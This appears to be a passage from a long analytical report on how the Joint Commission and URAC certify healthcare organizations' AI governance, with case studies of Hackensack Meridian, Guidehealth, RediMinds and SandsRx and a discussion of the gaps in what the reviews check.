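Walders told Healthcare Dive that the Joint Commission first considered prescribing who should take part in AI governance, perhaps with a model organization chart. It dropped the idea because the chief operating officer of a small hospital may also repair the boiler and draw patients' blood. Walders also described a clinic in Oklahoma that needs an ultrasound machine and buys one with AI in it. A rule requiring seven experts with different titles to vet the machine would be useless to a clinic with a handful of staff.

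Ken Grubbs, who heads the Joint Commission's accreditation and certification operations, said the commission had also asked organizations how much work the certification would involve and made changes in response. The certification is now a set of principles, and each organization decides how to put them into practice.

The organization also decides which machines need review. Walders thinks a CT scanner probably does and a laundry's washing machine doesn't, but this is only advice. The organization must write its criteria into its AI policy, so a reviewer can at least hold it to them.

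One objection is that applicants set their own standards. If one hospital promises to check its deterioration alert every month but does so only every other month, and another promises a yearly check and does it, a reviewer who compares practice with policy would fault only the first, even though it checks six times as often. That would give hospitals a reason to promise less.

Grubbs replied that the certification keeps the essential safety principles while letting small, rural and poorly funded hospitals find a model that works for them. Walders said the standards also need to be flexible because AI is changing rapidly. A requirement written around today's products could be obsolete before a hospital first renews its certification.

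This argument is more persuasive about job titles and committees than about testing. One person at the Oklahoma clinic can do the work of seven, but a misread ultrasound is as dangerous there as in a city hospital. Hackensack Meridian gets the same flexibility, even though it has 18 hospitals and lacks the clinic's reason for needing it.

The Joint Commission's earlier certification for health data is more specific. It requires hospitals of all sizes to have contracts that forbid the sale of de-identified data, and a procedure that lets patients opt out of having such data shared. A comparable rule for AI might be that no high-risk tool goes into use without results from local patients, whether the hospital, the vendor or an outside company does the testing. The full standards may contain such a rule. If they don't, much depends on the individual reviewer, who can still ask, for example,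 why a hospital's CT scanner isn't on the list.

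## How Hackensack Meridian governs AI and how it was reviewed

The Joint Commission had far more to review at Hackensack Meridian Health than it would at a small clinic. The system has 18 hospitals and more than 500 care locations across New Jersey, according to Digital Health Insights' *Four questions Hackensack Meridian asks before buying any AI tool* (2026). It also buys large software platforms with built-in AI from Epic, Google, Workday and ServiceNow, so it acquires AI tools even when it isn't looking for them.

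### The tools and their results

Healthcare Dive's report on the certification gave three examples of the network's AI: chatbots on providers' websites, a pilot of predictive software meant to improve the move into hospice care, and models that detect heart disease. Hackensack Meridian Health's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Transform Health Care* gives a longer list, which includes early detection of bladder tumors, screening for anxiety and cognitive disease from a patient's voice, and a robotic system for treating enlarged prostates. It gives no results for any of them.

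In a podcast summarized in Damo Consulting's *Reducing Clinician Burden and Unlocking Value Through AI*, Sameer Sethi, the network's chief AI officer, described a model that is probably the hospice pilot. It estimates a patient's chance of dying within six months. If the estimate is high enough, the clinician gets an alert suggesting a referral to palliative care, which relieves symptoms and can begin long before hospice. The clinician then decides whether to refer the patient. If the model misses a patient, palliative care may come late or never, while a false alert could lead to a needless and distressing conversation. To judge the model, an outsider would need to know how many flagged patients die within six months and whether patients now get palliative care earlier. The network does not appear to have published data on either.

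The network uses at least two commercial products for heart disease. HeartFlow's software turns a CT scan of the coronary arteries into a 3D model and calculates fractional flow reserve, which is roughly the share of the normal maximum blood flow that gets past a narrowing. The measure helps doctors decide whether a blockage needs treatment. CathWorks calculates it from ordinary X-ray images during a catheter procedure, so the doctor doesn't have to pass a pressure-sensing wire into the artery. Nine of the network's hospitals had HeartFlow and four had CathWorks, according to ROI-NJ's *Hackensack Meridian Mountainside Medical Center integrates AI-powered technologies for cutting-edge cardiac care* (2025). Hospital leaders praise the products' accuracy in the article but give no figures from their own patients.

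The network also builds its own tools, including a score for the risk of delirium, a sudden confusion common in older hospital patients. The algorithm uses more than 100 data points from the past 24 hours of a patient's record, according to Hackensack Meridian Health's *Data-Driven Tool Predicts Delirium Risk*.

Sethi has said most about a button that summarizes a patient's record. He told Becker's Healthcare in 2025 that the first version wrote one general summary for everyone. Clinicians wanted summaries suited to their own work, since an oncologist and a family doctor look for different things. His team wrote versions for nine specialties and later added lab values. By the time of the other podcast, the tool covered more than 15 specialties. Clinicians can rate the network's AI tools with a thumbs up or down. These ratings should catch clumsy or plainly wrong summaries, but they are much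 worse at catching omissions, because a doctor who relies on a summary may never learn that it left out a drug allergy.

The figures the network has made public mostly measure use or speed. Its partner Cadence, whose AI checks readings such as blood pressure from patients' homes, was monitoring more than 1,000 people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack Meridian taps AI to extend older adult care beyond hospital walls*. Sethi said automation had entered thousands of claims in two days, a job that would have taken a person an estimated four months.

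RWJBarnabas Health, a neighboring network, has published much more about one of its tools. On July 29, the day Hackensack Meridian announced its certification, RWJBarnabas and Rutgers published a study of an Epic alert for patient deterioration. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reported that the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the alert. The odds of death fell by about 24%, or 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' risk. Other improvements in care over the same period may have contributed. Still, the study provides direct evidence about patients, and Hackensack Meridian has released no comparable evidence with its certificate.

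### Who decides about a tool

According to Hackensack Meridian Health's *AI Governance Program*, three groups manage every AI tool in the network: a steering committee, an advisory group on clinical AI, and a working group for AI and automation. The network doesn't say publicly how they divide the work, but their names suggest that leaders set policy, clinicians advise on patient care, and the working group handles daily business.

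Sethi has described the structure as a pyramid in which technical staff evaluate a model first. A group from departments such as legal, finance, human resources and clinical care considers it next, and senior executives and the board oversee the process. The pyramid and the three groups may be the same arrangement.

Twenty departments help lead the program, including nursing, quality and safety, privacy, billing, patient experience, and "network growth". Patients and bioethics are not on the list. Bioethicists sat on an earlier AI committee with data scientists, physicians and lawyers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack forms committee to guide strategic AI integration*. They may now take part through another department, and the network says they worked on the delirium score.

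So many departments are likely to spot more kinds of problems than a few technical staff would. They can also make it hard to tell who has the authority to turn a tool off, and the network hasn't publicly explained who does. Joel Klein, its chief digital and information officer, told Digital Health Insights that governance should include people with something useful to add but doesn't need 500 of them.

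### From proposal to monitoring

The network says it puts every proposed use of AI through a structured evaluation, whether its own staff or a vendor built the tool. Its governance program also covers automation. Evaluators consider the effect on care, the risk to patients, privacy, and whether the tool fits the network's priorities. Once a tool is in use, staff are supposed to keep reporting on its performance, outcomes and risks. The network has not made public how often they do this or how bad a result would have to be for it to retire a tool.

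More is known about the early steps. In 2025, Binkley, Bouslov, Zaidi and colleagues published a framework for assessing vendors' AI in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. Charles Binkley directs AI ethics and quality at the network's medical school, and Sethi designed the adoption framework, according to Hackensack Meridian School of Medicine's *HMSOM Professor Proposes Model to Leverage A.I. in Healthcare* (2025). A trade summary, *Early ROI Focused Framework for Vendor AI in Healthcare*, describes its four parts:

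1. Staff check that the tool serves one of the health system's existing goals.
2. A senior executive sponsors the tool, secures money for it and deals with obstacles.
3. Staff define the problem, ask whether something other than AI would solve it better, and estimate the benefits and the full cost, including validation and maintenance.
4. Staff rate the tool's risk in 12 areas, such as cybersecurity, fairness, performance and patient safety, and give some areas more weight than others.

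Under the fourth part, the summary button would rate as high risk for its type of model, because generative AI can invent facts. The six-month mortality model would rate lower on that point if it works from structured data such as test results. Any tool rates as high risk for performance if nobody has independently evaluated it, and the rating also rises if the vendor gives only limited access to its training data. Binkley and colleagues identify three areas as high risk: clinical documentation and decision support, quality and patient safety, and enterprise risk, which includes damage to the organization's reputation.

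A weighted score can hide a serious problem if staff simply average the ratings. Suppose they give each area 1 point for low risk and 3 points for high risk, and count the three high-risk areas double. A tool that rates high on patient safety and low on everything else would score

(2 × 3 + 13 × 1) ÷ 15 ≈ 1.3,

which is close to the lowest possible score of 1. A better rule would send every tool with a high patient safety rating for closer review, whatever its average. The network may well have such a rule, but it hasn't published one.

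The framework is largely about money, as the phrase "return on investment" in its full title shows. Binkley wants hospitals to treat AI as "a significant and sustainable business investment". This can help patients too, since a hospital that has written down what a tool should achieve can more easily notice when it doesn't. But three of the four parts concern whether the tool is worth having, and the executive sponsor has a personal stake in whether it is.

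Klein asks similar questions about vendors' products: whether the network needs the tool, whether it already owns something that could do the job, whether it can introduce the tool responsibly, and whether the tool will still be sustainable months or years later. He prefers to start with the big platforms the network already pays for and to use small companies' products only until the platforms catch up. Buying every slightly better product would leave the network with a "jumbled garage sale" of tools that all update at different times.

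That is a sensible way to limit the number of tools that need watching, but it makes new AI features easier to miss. A hospital has an obvious occasion to review a product when it buys one, but a vendor may add an AI feature to software that nurses already use without a new purchase. Someone then has to notice the feature and send it for review. Hackensack Meridian says its process covers every use of AI, so these features should go through it too.

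The network also adopts AI quickly. Sethi said it put its first generative AI tool into use within about three months of ChatGPT's release and had close to nine such uses by 2025. His approach is to release a tool as soon as it passes the safety checks and improve it afterward. This let clinicians shape the tool that summarizes records, but it is riskier for an alert that predicts death, because a poor first version can harm patients and families.

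### The seven pillars and the four-year-old framework

Lauren Koniaris, the network's chief medical informatics officer, told Healthcare Dive that the network weighs every potential AI tool against seven "governance pillars" before the tool reaches a clinical setting. The network does not appear to have published a list of these pillars. They are separate from its six focus areas for AI, which begin with disease detection. Its chief executive explained in Becker's Hospital Review's *From AI optimism to outcomes* that the focus areas set priorities for investment.

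The pillars could correspond to the seven elements of the Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance, or to the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework, which the network says it draws on, but without the list this is guesswork. The omission is odd, because naming seven principles would reveal no trade secrets and would help patients understand what the network looks for.

Koniaris also said the governance framework had been in use for four years, which would date it to 2022. That is plausible, because Sethi arrived around then to run data and analytics. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How Hackensack Meridian is building equity into its AI*, Kash Patel, who held Klein's post earlier, described a formal group with ethics, compliance and legal staff. The group used "gate reviews", in which members asked at each stage whether an idea was feasible, safe and equitable. The committees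 have changed since then, so some of the rules the Joint Commission reviewed in 2026 may be much less than four years old.

Sethi credits much of the AI effort to the sponsorship of Robert Garrett, the chief executive, who is due to retire in 2027. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health CEO to retire next year* that the board plans to name a successor by the end of March that year. The new chief executive could keep the committees but change how much attention they get.

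### The review, as Klein described it

Klein said that for the tracer, the Joint Commission's reviewer picked a tool from the network's AI inventory and asked for the vendor's contract and the records of how the network had evaluated the tool, introduced it and rated its risk.

The contract was with one of the network's biggest corporate partners. Klein called it very long and complicated, and said the two sides had negotiated it extensively. He didn't name the partner, but it may have been Epic, Google, Workday or ServiceNow, which he listed among the network's big platforms in the other interview.

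Klein thought this was a good choice because it let the network show how it handles a complex partnership. It may also have made the network's governance look better than it is, since a health system is likely to put its best lawyers and analysts on its largest contracts. Any gaps in its governance are more likely to be in a small product that one department bought years ago.

The reviewer then questioned several people, including users of the tool. Klein said such conversations can reveal whether staff follow a tool slavishly, find that it gets in their way, or don't know it exists. An emergency room nurse said staff there treat the AI's output as another data point, like a white blood cell count or blood glucose level, and consider it along with everything else they know about the patient.

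This is much better than obeying the software or ignoring it. But unlike a blood test, an AI score may already take other test results into account. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a serious infection, and a high white cell count triples the odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. An AI score then comes back high, but only because the software used the same white cell count. A nurse who treats the score as separate evidence and triples the odds again would put the chance at 50%, when it is still 25%. Staff need to know roughly what goes into a score to use it well, which is a good reason to train them on each tool.

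The nurse's answer is also only one person's, and an executive chose it for an interview about the network's success. Other staff may have given less quotable answers.

The certification took three weeks, according to Healthcare Dive. That is quick for a network of 18 hospitals, though one that already had its policies, inventory and committees would mainly have had to present them. It isn't clear whether the three weeks include preparation, or how much of that time the reviewer spent with the network's staff. Many other basic facts about the review are also missing.

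| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which tools did the reviewer trace? | At least one, from a large corporate partner; no names |
| How many of the 18 hospitals did the reviewer examine? | Nothing |
| Who answered questions? | Several people, including an emergency room nurse |
| What problems did the reviewer find? | Nothing |
| Did the network have to correct anything? | Nothing |
| How well do the reviewed tools perform? | Nothing |

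Nearly all of this account comes from the network and the certifier. The trade articles rely on interviews with Klein and Koniaris, who both had good reason to present the review favorably. Ken Grubbs of the Joint Commission commended the network in its announcement, but the Joint Commission charges for the certification and wants other hospitals to apply. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, called the certification an "exciting milestone", but CHAI wrote the playbooks behind it. The account may still be accurate, but nobody without a stake in the program has described the review.

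The announcement contains a small example of why AI output needs checking. Hackensack Meridian Health opened it with a list of key takeaways labeled "AI generated". According to one takeaway, patients can ask their care team to explain how AI may support their care. That offer doesn't appear in the text below the list, which mentions only that training helps staff explain the tools confidently and that the Joint Commission looked at how the network educates patients.

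### Earlier firsts

Hackensack Meridian has been the first to earn new Joint Commission certifications before. In 2023 its flagship, Hackensack University Medical Center, became the first US hospital to earn the Joint Commission's health care equity certification. The hospital already held 30 other Joint Commission certifications, the most of any US hospital, according to Hackensack Meridian Health's *Hackensack Meridian's Flagship Hackensack University Medical Center Becomes First in the Nation*. In 2024 four of the network's hospitals were the first to earn the sustainable health care certification. Hackensack Meridian Health said that the four had measured three sources of greenhouse gas emissions and written a plan to reduce them, and that the Joint Commission reviewed the hospitals by video.

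The network has been first three times, which is unlikely to be luck. It evidently watches for new certifications and prepares for them early, and it has announced each one as "first in the nation" or something close to it. Klein said the network applied to compare its work with its own standards and the industry's, and perhaps to show others what works. Publicity was probably a motive as well, but that doesn't mean the governance is poor.

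This history may also help explain the three weeks. Staff who have been through dozens of certifications know which documents a reviewer will want and which colleagues to involve. A hospital applying for its first certification could govern AI just as carefully but take much longer to prove it.

In its equity review, the Joint Commission looked at results as well as procedures. Inspectors visited the hospital, checked more than 40 standards, and examined three measures of quality or safety, broken down by patients' social and demographic characteristics. These measures could include rates of cesarean birth or pressure injuries. The AI reviewer asked for the data the network had used to evaluate one tool, but no public account of the AI review mentions a required result broken down by patient group, such as how often an alert misses older patients compared with younger ones.

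### Whether others have followed

As of early December 2026, six months after the program's launch, no second organization appears to have announced that it holds the Joint Commission's AI certification. One may still hold it, since a second certification would attract much less press coverage. Klein said the network just happened to complete the assessment first, which suggests that others had at least started. Anderson told Healthcare Dive in August that many of CHAI's member health systems were preparing to follow.

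A slow start would not be surprising, because a hospital that began from nothing in June would have had to write an AI policy, find and list its AI tools, and train its staff before a reviewer's visit would be useful. Hackensack Meridian says it had already been working on its governance for four years.

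## URAC's accreditation and the first three companies to earn it

The Joint Commission certifies organizations that provide care, most of which buy at least some of their AI. URAC also reviews companies that build AI, and one company can earn accreditation as both a developer and a user. Guidehealth and RediMinds earned it as both, while SandsRx earned it as a user.

### Who wrote the standards

URAC convened a committee of 29 experts to help develop the program. They came from insurers, health care providers, pharmacies, technology companies and legal teams, Fierce Healthcare reported. Raths's *First Organizations Earn URAC’s AI Accreditation* lists some of their employers: Verily, a health data company that began at Google; AHIP, the trade association of health insurers; the New York hospital network Northwell Health; Aidoc, which sells AI for reading medical scans; and the drug maker Pfizer.

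These people know the technology well, but some of their employers have an interest in how demanding the standards are, since Aidoc could apply as a developer and Northwell as a user. URAC posts new programs for comment before releasing them, according to its *Everything you need to know to help with your accreditation process*, so outsiders have at least one chance to object.

Shawn Griffin, URAC's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that URAC had developed its AI accreditation faster than its other programs. URAC launched it in the third quarter of 2025, meeting the target reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Why URAC Sees Urgency in Creating an AI Accreditation in Healthcare* (2025). Griffin expected to revise the standards within a few months of the first accreditations.

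Anyone can download version 1.0 of the full standards for $295 (URAC, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2025). The headings are available for free in Griffin's *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* (2026), which lists them for a national group of state legislators who work on insurance law.

### What every applicant must show

Developers and users share eight standards, which contain 24 separate requirements in three groups.

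**Risk management** covers compliance with the law, contracts, and the privacy and security of patients' information. It also includes an impact analysis, a scalability analysis, a technical analysis and a business continuity plan. Judging by these names, the company that sells our community hospital its deterioration alert would have to consider what happens to patients if the alert fails and whether the software still works in forty hospitals instead of four, and the hospital would need a plan for when the system goes down.

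**Business management** covers written policies, oversight of outsourced work, staff training and a code of ethics. An applicant must also have clinical, technical and ethical leadership for its AI.

**Performance monitoring** requires a quality management program that collects and analyzes data.

Only 13 of the 24 requirements fall under standards that URAC labels as specific to AI. The other 11 include checks on clinicians' credentials and new employees' backgrounds, which any health care company should do with or without AI. Including these general requirements makes sense because a company that can't keep its policies up to date is unlikely to keep track of its algorithms. URAC probably reuses them from its other programs, so a company with another URAC accreditation may have much of the paperwork ready before it considers its AI.

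### The separate standards for developers and users

Developers must meet 14 further requirements and users 10. A company that applies in both roles therefore has 48 to meet.

| Subject | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|
| Management | A plan for managing its AI, with a yearly evaluation | The same, for the AI it uses |
| Building the tool | How it built and trained the system; how it governs the data | None |
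| Testing | Tests before release; validation; handling of drift and false findings | Tests and monitoring in its own setting; a check that the tool suits its own population |
| Staff | None | Training on the tool's intended use, the population it suits and its results |
| Use | None | An assessment of responsible use |
| Disclosure | Intended use, ethics, data features, testing and performance limits | Procedures for disclosing that it uses AI, and the impact of that use |

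To meet URAC's standards for users of AI, the community hospital, whose alert was developed on another hospital's patients, would have to show how it tests the alert on its own wards and how it knows that the alert suits its own patients. Public information about the Joint Commission's certification is less explicit about local testing.

The vendor's disclosures would help too. A vendor can't know what share of a new customer's patients will deteriorate, but it can warn the customer before the sale that this share affects how many alerts will be false.

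But the headings don't show how good a test has to be, and URAC has published no minimum accuracy for a deterioration alert or any other tool. According to Fierce Healthcare, users submit plans that include how they will test and monitor AI in their own settings. Griffin said URAC would not expect a community health center and a large academic hospital to have identical arrangements, and that it asks applicants to "Tell us what your plan is". As with the Joint Commission, much depends on what the applicant promises.

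### The review, step by step

URAC uses much the same process for all its programs. URAC's *We are here to guide you every step of the way* explains it to applicants:

1. **Application.** The organization signs a contract, appoints a contact person, and uploads its policies, reports and descriptions of its procedures. It must point to the exact passage that meets each requirement. If it doesn't, the reviewer scores the document "Not Met".
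2. **Desktop review.** The reviewer scores the documents and explains in writing what is missing.
3. **Requests for information.** The organization revises its documents or sends new ones, in up to two rounds.
4. **Validation review.** The same reviewer meets staff and leaders, in person or by video, and examines files to see whether daily practice matches the policies. The organization gets the agenda about a month ahead.
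5. **Decision.** The reviewer writes a summary that leaves out the organization's name. A committee of health care experts decides within 90 days of the validation review, and the organization hears within ten business days.
6. **Monitoring.** URAC picks some organizations at random for a check partway through the term, and tells them in advance.

The review usually takes four to five months from the application, and the accreditation lasts three years. The fee depends on the program and on factors such as the applicant's size and number of sites. URAC doesn't publish the amounts, and it doesn't refund organizations that fail.

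URAC describes the requests for information as an alternative to denying an application that has mistakes or gaps, so companies can improve their policies during the review. That is probably good for patients, because a company that fixes a weak policy is safer than one that is turned away and changes nothing. But accreditation then shows that the policies were adequate by the end of the process, and a policy written in the second round may be only weeks old when the reviewer checks whether staff follow it. The reviewer is also checking work they helped improve.

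The committee is supposed to correct for favoritism. Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that "Nobody can buy our accreditation", and hiding the applicant's name makes it harder to favor a famous company. But in a program this small, committee members may still be able to identify applicants. A member who reads about an AI developer with a center for payment disputes could probably guess that it is RediMinds. The committee also relies on a summary by a reviewer who knows the applicant's name.

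URAC's review staff are all nurses and pharmacists, with an average of 25 years of clinical experience. They are well placed to notice that a nurse on a night shift has no time to respond to an alert, but judging a developer's tests takes other skills. For example, if a company tests its software on some of the same patient records it used for training, the software will appear to perform better than it will on new patients, and a reviewer has to know to ask about the overlap. Some committee members have expertise in technology, but they see only the summary. URAC may bring in data scientists for the AI reviews, but its public description of the process doesn't mention any.

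AI products can also change a lot in three years. The yearly evaluation of the management plan should help. URAC requires organizations to report material changes within 30 days. Its examples, which aren't exhaustive, include a new owner, a new address and a government investigation, but not replacing the model inside an accredited company's product.

### What the seal covers

URAC's *Health Care AI*, a page for developers, invites them to position their product as "the gold standard for safety, equity, and compliance", but a disclaimer at the bottom says that accreditation "does not certify legal/regulatory compliance or AI system safety/effectiveness". URAC's page for users promises to help hospitals demonstrate that their AI tools are "safe, ethical, effective and ready for patient care", but carries the same disclaimer.

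The disclaimer is more accurate than the slogan, because no step in the process URAC describes involves running the software or measuring how often it is right. The reviewer can find out whether the alert's vendor tested it and disclosed the results, but a hospital that buys from an accredited vendor still has to do its own testing of the alert. A hospital executive who sees the seal in a sales presentation is much more likely to have heard the slogan than to have read the disclaimer.

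Trade press coverage also needs to be read with care. On August 28, Gaikwad (2026) published an account in *Under the Microscope* of going through the review, with a summary line saying that URAC's program ensures trustworthy AI governance. According to the disclaimer, accreditation shows only that an organization conforms to URAC's process and governance standards. *Why AI governance in healthcare starts with understanding, not fear*, in Becker's Hospital Review, is an interview labeled "Sponsored" with Jennifer Richards, URAC's senior director of product management. Richards says URAC helps organizations understand what they need to do to comply with the law, but she does acknowledge that "We don't tell them whether they are compliant".

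### Guidehealth: choosing who gets help

Guidehealth sells technology and services to health plans and health systems. URAC (2026) accredited it as both a developer and a user of AI that supports value-based care and population health. In value-based care, an insurer bases part of what it pays doctors and hospitals on whether they keep patients healthy and costs down, rather than on each visit or test. Population health means looking across a group of patients to find those who need attention. Guidehealth's AI connects such patients with care programs.

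The main danger is that the software passes over someone who needs help. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 members with diabetes and a nursing program with room for 50, and it picks the members who are predicted to cost the most. Two members are equally ill, but one saw several doctors last year, at a cost of $9,000, while the other couldn't get time off work, saw a doctor once, and cost $600. Software trained on past spending will rank the first far above the second, who may never hear of the program. URAC's announcement doesn't describe how Guidehealth's software selects patients, so the software may avoid this mistake, but any tool of this type has to account for it.

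In *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, Pennic (2026) described the accreditation as verifying human oversight of Guidehealth's nurse care management and patient contacts. But as with the deterioration alert, a nurse can't correct the software about patients it never flags. For those patients, the important step is the earlier check of whether the software suits the population.

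Guidehealth both builds AI tools and uses them, so its own staff have to question them, whereas a hospital buying a tool has reasons to doubt the seller. One advantage of this arrangement is that the nurses who notice a problem work for, or at least with, the people who can fix it. But an outside review is more valuable at such a company, because nobody else may be questioning the tools.

Guidehealth has been the least specific of the three companies about what the review changed. Michael Gleeson, its chief growth and technology officer, said accreditation ensures that the company's approach puts oversight and patient safety first, but he did not name any policy or tool it had changed.

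Guidehealth also holds a URAC accreditation in utilization management, the process of deciding whether a treatment is necessary enough for a health plan to cover. Mistakes in these decisions can directly deny patients care. URAC's description of the AI accreditation mentions care programs and care management but not coverage decisions, so holding both accreditations doesn't establish that URAC has approved AI that helps make those decisions.

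### RediMinds: settling payment disputes

RediMinds is a technology and AI consulting firm that specializes in health care. URAC accredited it as both a developer and a user of the technology behind its Center for Independent Dispute Resolution.

The patient is not a party to these disputes over medical bills. Since 2022, the federal No Surprises Act has protected insured patients from most surprise bills for emergency care, and for treatment by out-of-network doctors at in-network hospitals. If a woman breaks her ankle and the emergency doctor who treats her has no contract with her insurer, she pays roughly what she would for an in-network doctor, and the doctor and the insurer have to agree on the rest.

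The doctor and the insurer first negotiate for 30 business days. If that fails, either side can take the case to an independent body that the federal government has certified for this purpose. Each side submits one offer with supporting evidence, and the body must choose one of the two. If the doctor asks for $3,000 and the insurer offers $1,000, the doctor gets one of those amounts. The losing side pays the body's fee.

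According to URAC, RediMinds uses AI for case management and data workflows at the center. *Trusted Independent Review*, a website that appears to belong to the center, offers tools for handling surprise billing disputes.

The AI doesn't choose the winner in either description. It more likely sorts documents, pulls out the figures and moves each case through the process.

Mistakes at that stage can still decide a case. If the software reads the insurer's offer as $100 instead of $1,000, or leaves out the page showing that the fracture was unusually complicated, the person deciding may choose the wrong offer and send $2,000 to the wrong side. A small bias could matter more than an occasional mistake. If the software tends to leave out material from long attachments, and doctors send longer ones than insurers do, its errors will favor insurers across thousands of cases, even if no single case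 looks suspicious.

The woman with the broken ankle owes the same whoever wins the dispute. Her main risk is to her privacy, because the file may contain details of her treatment. Approval of RediMinds' AI governance therefore mostly concerns fairness and confidentiality, and has little to do with patient safety in the usual sense. URAC has a separate designation for the work of dispute resolution bodies, and a company called FHAS was the first to earn it.

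Madhu Reddiboina, the founder and chief executive of RediMinds, said the review had led the company to examine how people use AI from day to day. RediMinds strengthened its training on shadow AI, clarified what employees may enter into public AI tools, and expanded its disclosures.

### SandsRx: AI in a specialty pharmacy

SandsRx is a specialty pharmacy, the kind that supplies expensive drugs for complex conditions such as cancer or multiple sclerosis. These drugs often need refrigeration, close monitoring or an insurer's approval. URAC accredited SandsRx for using AI to run its operations more efficiently and serve more patients. Neither URAC nor the company named the AI tools in the announcement.

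Pharmacy operations include getting the right drug to the right person on time, so software errors can harm patients. Software that schedules refills could delay a delivery by a week, and a patient could miss doses of a drug that has no substitute at a local pharmacy. Software that reads faxed prescriptions could mistake 15 milligrams for 1.5. Pharmacy Times (2026) cited a 2025 review that warned of biased algorithms and inconsistent performance, and called for continuous human oversight as AI moves from experiments into routine use.

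As a user, SandsRx had to show that it tests its tools in its own setting and trains its staff. It didn't have to show how the tools were built or trained, and for that information it depends on what its vendors disclose.

Stephen McGee, SandsRx's chief compliance officer, said the review had challenged the company to strengthen how it evaluates, monitors and governs AI. His statement gives more detail than Guidehealth's, but it does not make clear what a SandsRx pharmacist now does differently.

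### Shadow AI and what staff may type

RediMinds' changes concern employees pasting confidential files into public chatbots, a problem that formal reviews easily miss. An employee on a deadline can paste in a 60-page dispute file and get a summary in seconds, and the employer may never find out. The file might contain a patient's diagnosis and one side's confidential offer, and the company that runs the chatbot may keep the text or train on it, depending on its terms.

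A rule on data entry has to be specific enough to follow while entering the data. Asking a chatbot what a billing code means reveals nothing about anyone, but pasting in a patient's record reveals information about that patient. Deleting the name may not be enough, because a rare diagnosis, a hospital and a date can together identify someone. RediMinds hasn't published its rules, so it isn't clear what they allow.

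None of URAC's published headings mentions shadow AI. It could fall under internal safeguards for patients' information or under staff training, and RediMinds' experience suggests it does come up.

Training helps people who didn't know the rule more than people who know it but are in a hurry. The second group may need an approved tool that is as convenient as the forbidden one. RediMinds didn't report how much unauthorized use it had found, or whether it declined afterward. But RediMinds advises other companies on AI and still found room to improve, so hospitals and pharmacies with less expertise probably have more to fix.

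### Human review of outputs

The usual safeguard against a wrong output is a person who checks it. In the sponsored interview, Richards recommended that organizations decide in advance what happens when an output looks wrong or someone wants to override the system, and how clinicians' professional responsibility applies. In an op-ed summarized in URAC's *Shawn Griffin*, Griffin said that staff need to understand where a tool may fall short and when to question it.

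Human review does not appear in the headings of URAC's standards. The closest headings cover training on a tool's results and assessment of responsible use. The full standards may include more on human review.

Human checking can get worse as software gets better. Suppose SandsRx had software that misread 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions (the figures here are made up). A pharmacist who caught 90% of the errors would miss 2. Suppose an update then halved the errors to 10, but the pharmacist now saw mistakes so rarely that their attention slipped and they caught only 70%, missing 3. More errors would reach patients, but a manager who looked only at the software's accuracy would think things had improved.

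NAIRO, an association of organizations that carry out independent medical reviews, makes a more concrete proposal in its position paper on AI. The paper calls for training reviewers to question the software's output and for documenting their authority to override it in each case. It also lists URAC's accreditation among the standards that AI-assisted programs should follow. Such records would let an outsider see how often reviewers disagree with the software. If reviewers at a dispute center changed nothing in 500 cases, the software might be excellent, or the reviewers might not be reading its summaries. Adding a few deliberate errors to the queue would help show which explanation is right.

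### From three companies to eight

By September 4, 2026, URAC had accredited eight organizations, adding DrRx, Hive Solutions, Managed Medical Review Organization, Pharmesol and TimelyCare to the first three. The eight work in fields including pharmacy, virtual behavioral health care, independent medical review and care management.

URAC called the program one of the fastest-adopted in its history and took this as a sign of growing demand. The apparent surge, five new names in a month after nearly eleven months with none, may simply reflect reviews that finished at about the same time. A review takes four to five months, so most of the eight had probably applied by the spring, before any of the publicity.

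URAC does not appear to have announced any more accreditations since then, but that isn't strong evidence of a slowdown. A company that read about the first three on August 3 and applied that day could expect a decision between early December and early January.

### How the two programs compare

| | URAC | Joint Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Hospitals, insurers, pharmacies, technology companies and others | Health care organizations |
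| Role | Developer, user or both | User |
| What the reviewer examines | Policies and other documents, interviews, files | Policies, the AI inventory, and documents and interviews about selected tools |
| Does the reviewer test products? | No | No |
| Length of approval | Three years | Not public |
| Organizations known to hold it in early December 2026 | Eight | One |

Based on how each body describes its method, the Joint Commission's tracer has an advantage over URAC's review because it can expose a gap between departments even when each one's paperwork looks fine. URAC's reviewers also interview staff and compare practice with policy, but the applicant chooses which documents to cite for each requirement. URAC's advantages are that it can question the company that built the tool, it explicitly requires local testing, and a hospital or journalist can read its exact requirements for $295.

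### Why no hospital system is among the eight

Griffin's slides list hospitals first among the users for whom URAC designed the program. Hospitals also know URAC already. According to an older URAC page, its accredited organizations include 14 of the top 20 US hospitals, though the accreditation probably often covers a specialty pharmacy rather than the whole hospital.

Money is a likely reason. URAC tells developers that accreditation can speed up sales by reassuring buyers, and it tells all applicants that some employers have begun asking for certain accreditations when they choose contractors. A company like Guidehealth can show the seal to every health plan it wants as a customer. A hospital has few customers of that kind, and patients who arrive by ambulance don't choose it for its AI policies.

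Timing probably mattered too. The Joint Commission was already developing its own program when URAC's opened, so a hospital that dealt with the Joint Commission anyway had good reason to wait.

Large hospital systems also have more work to do than pharmacies, which may have only a handful of AI tools. Griffin told Healthcare Innovation in 2025 that he had seen organizations claim thousands of uses for AI, according to Raths. A large hospital system that hadn't already begun would need far longer than five months to test each of those locally, check that it suits the patients and train staff to use it. Northwell Health, which had an expert on the committee that helped write the standards, isn't among the eight either.

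## Whether reviewing an organization's AI governance makes patients safer

Neither the Joint Commission nor URAC appears to have published evidence that patients do better at organizations that pass its AI review, but the programs are too new for that to count against them. Accreditation of whole hospitals is much older, and researchers have studied whether it helps patients for more than twenty years. Their results are the best available guide to what the AI reviews might achieve, though an imprecise one, because hospital accreditation covers everything from fire doors to surgery.

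### Procedures, practice and patients

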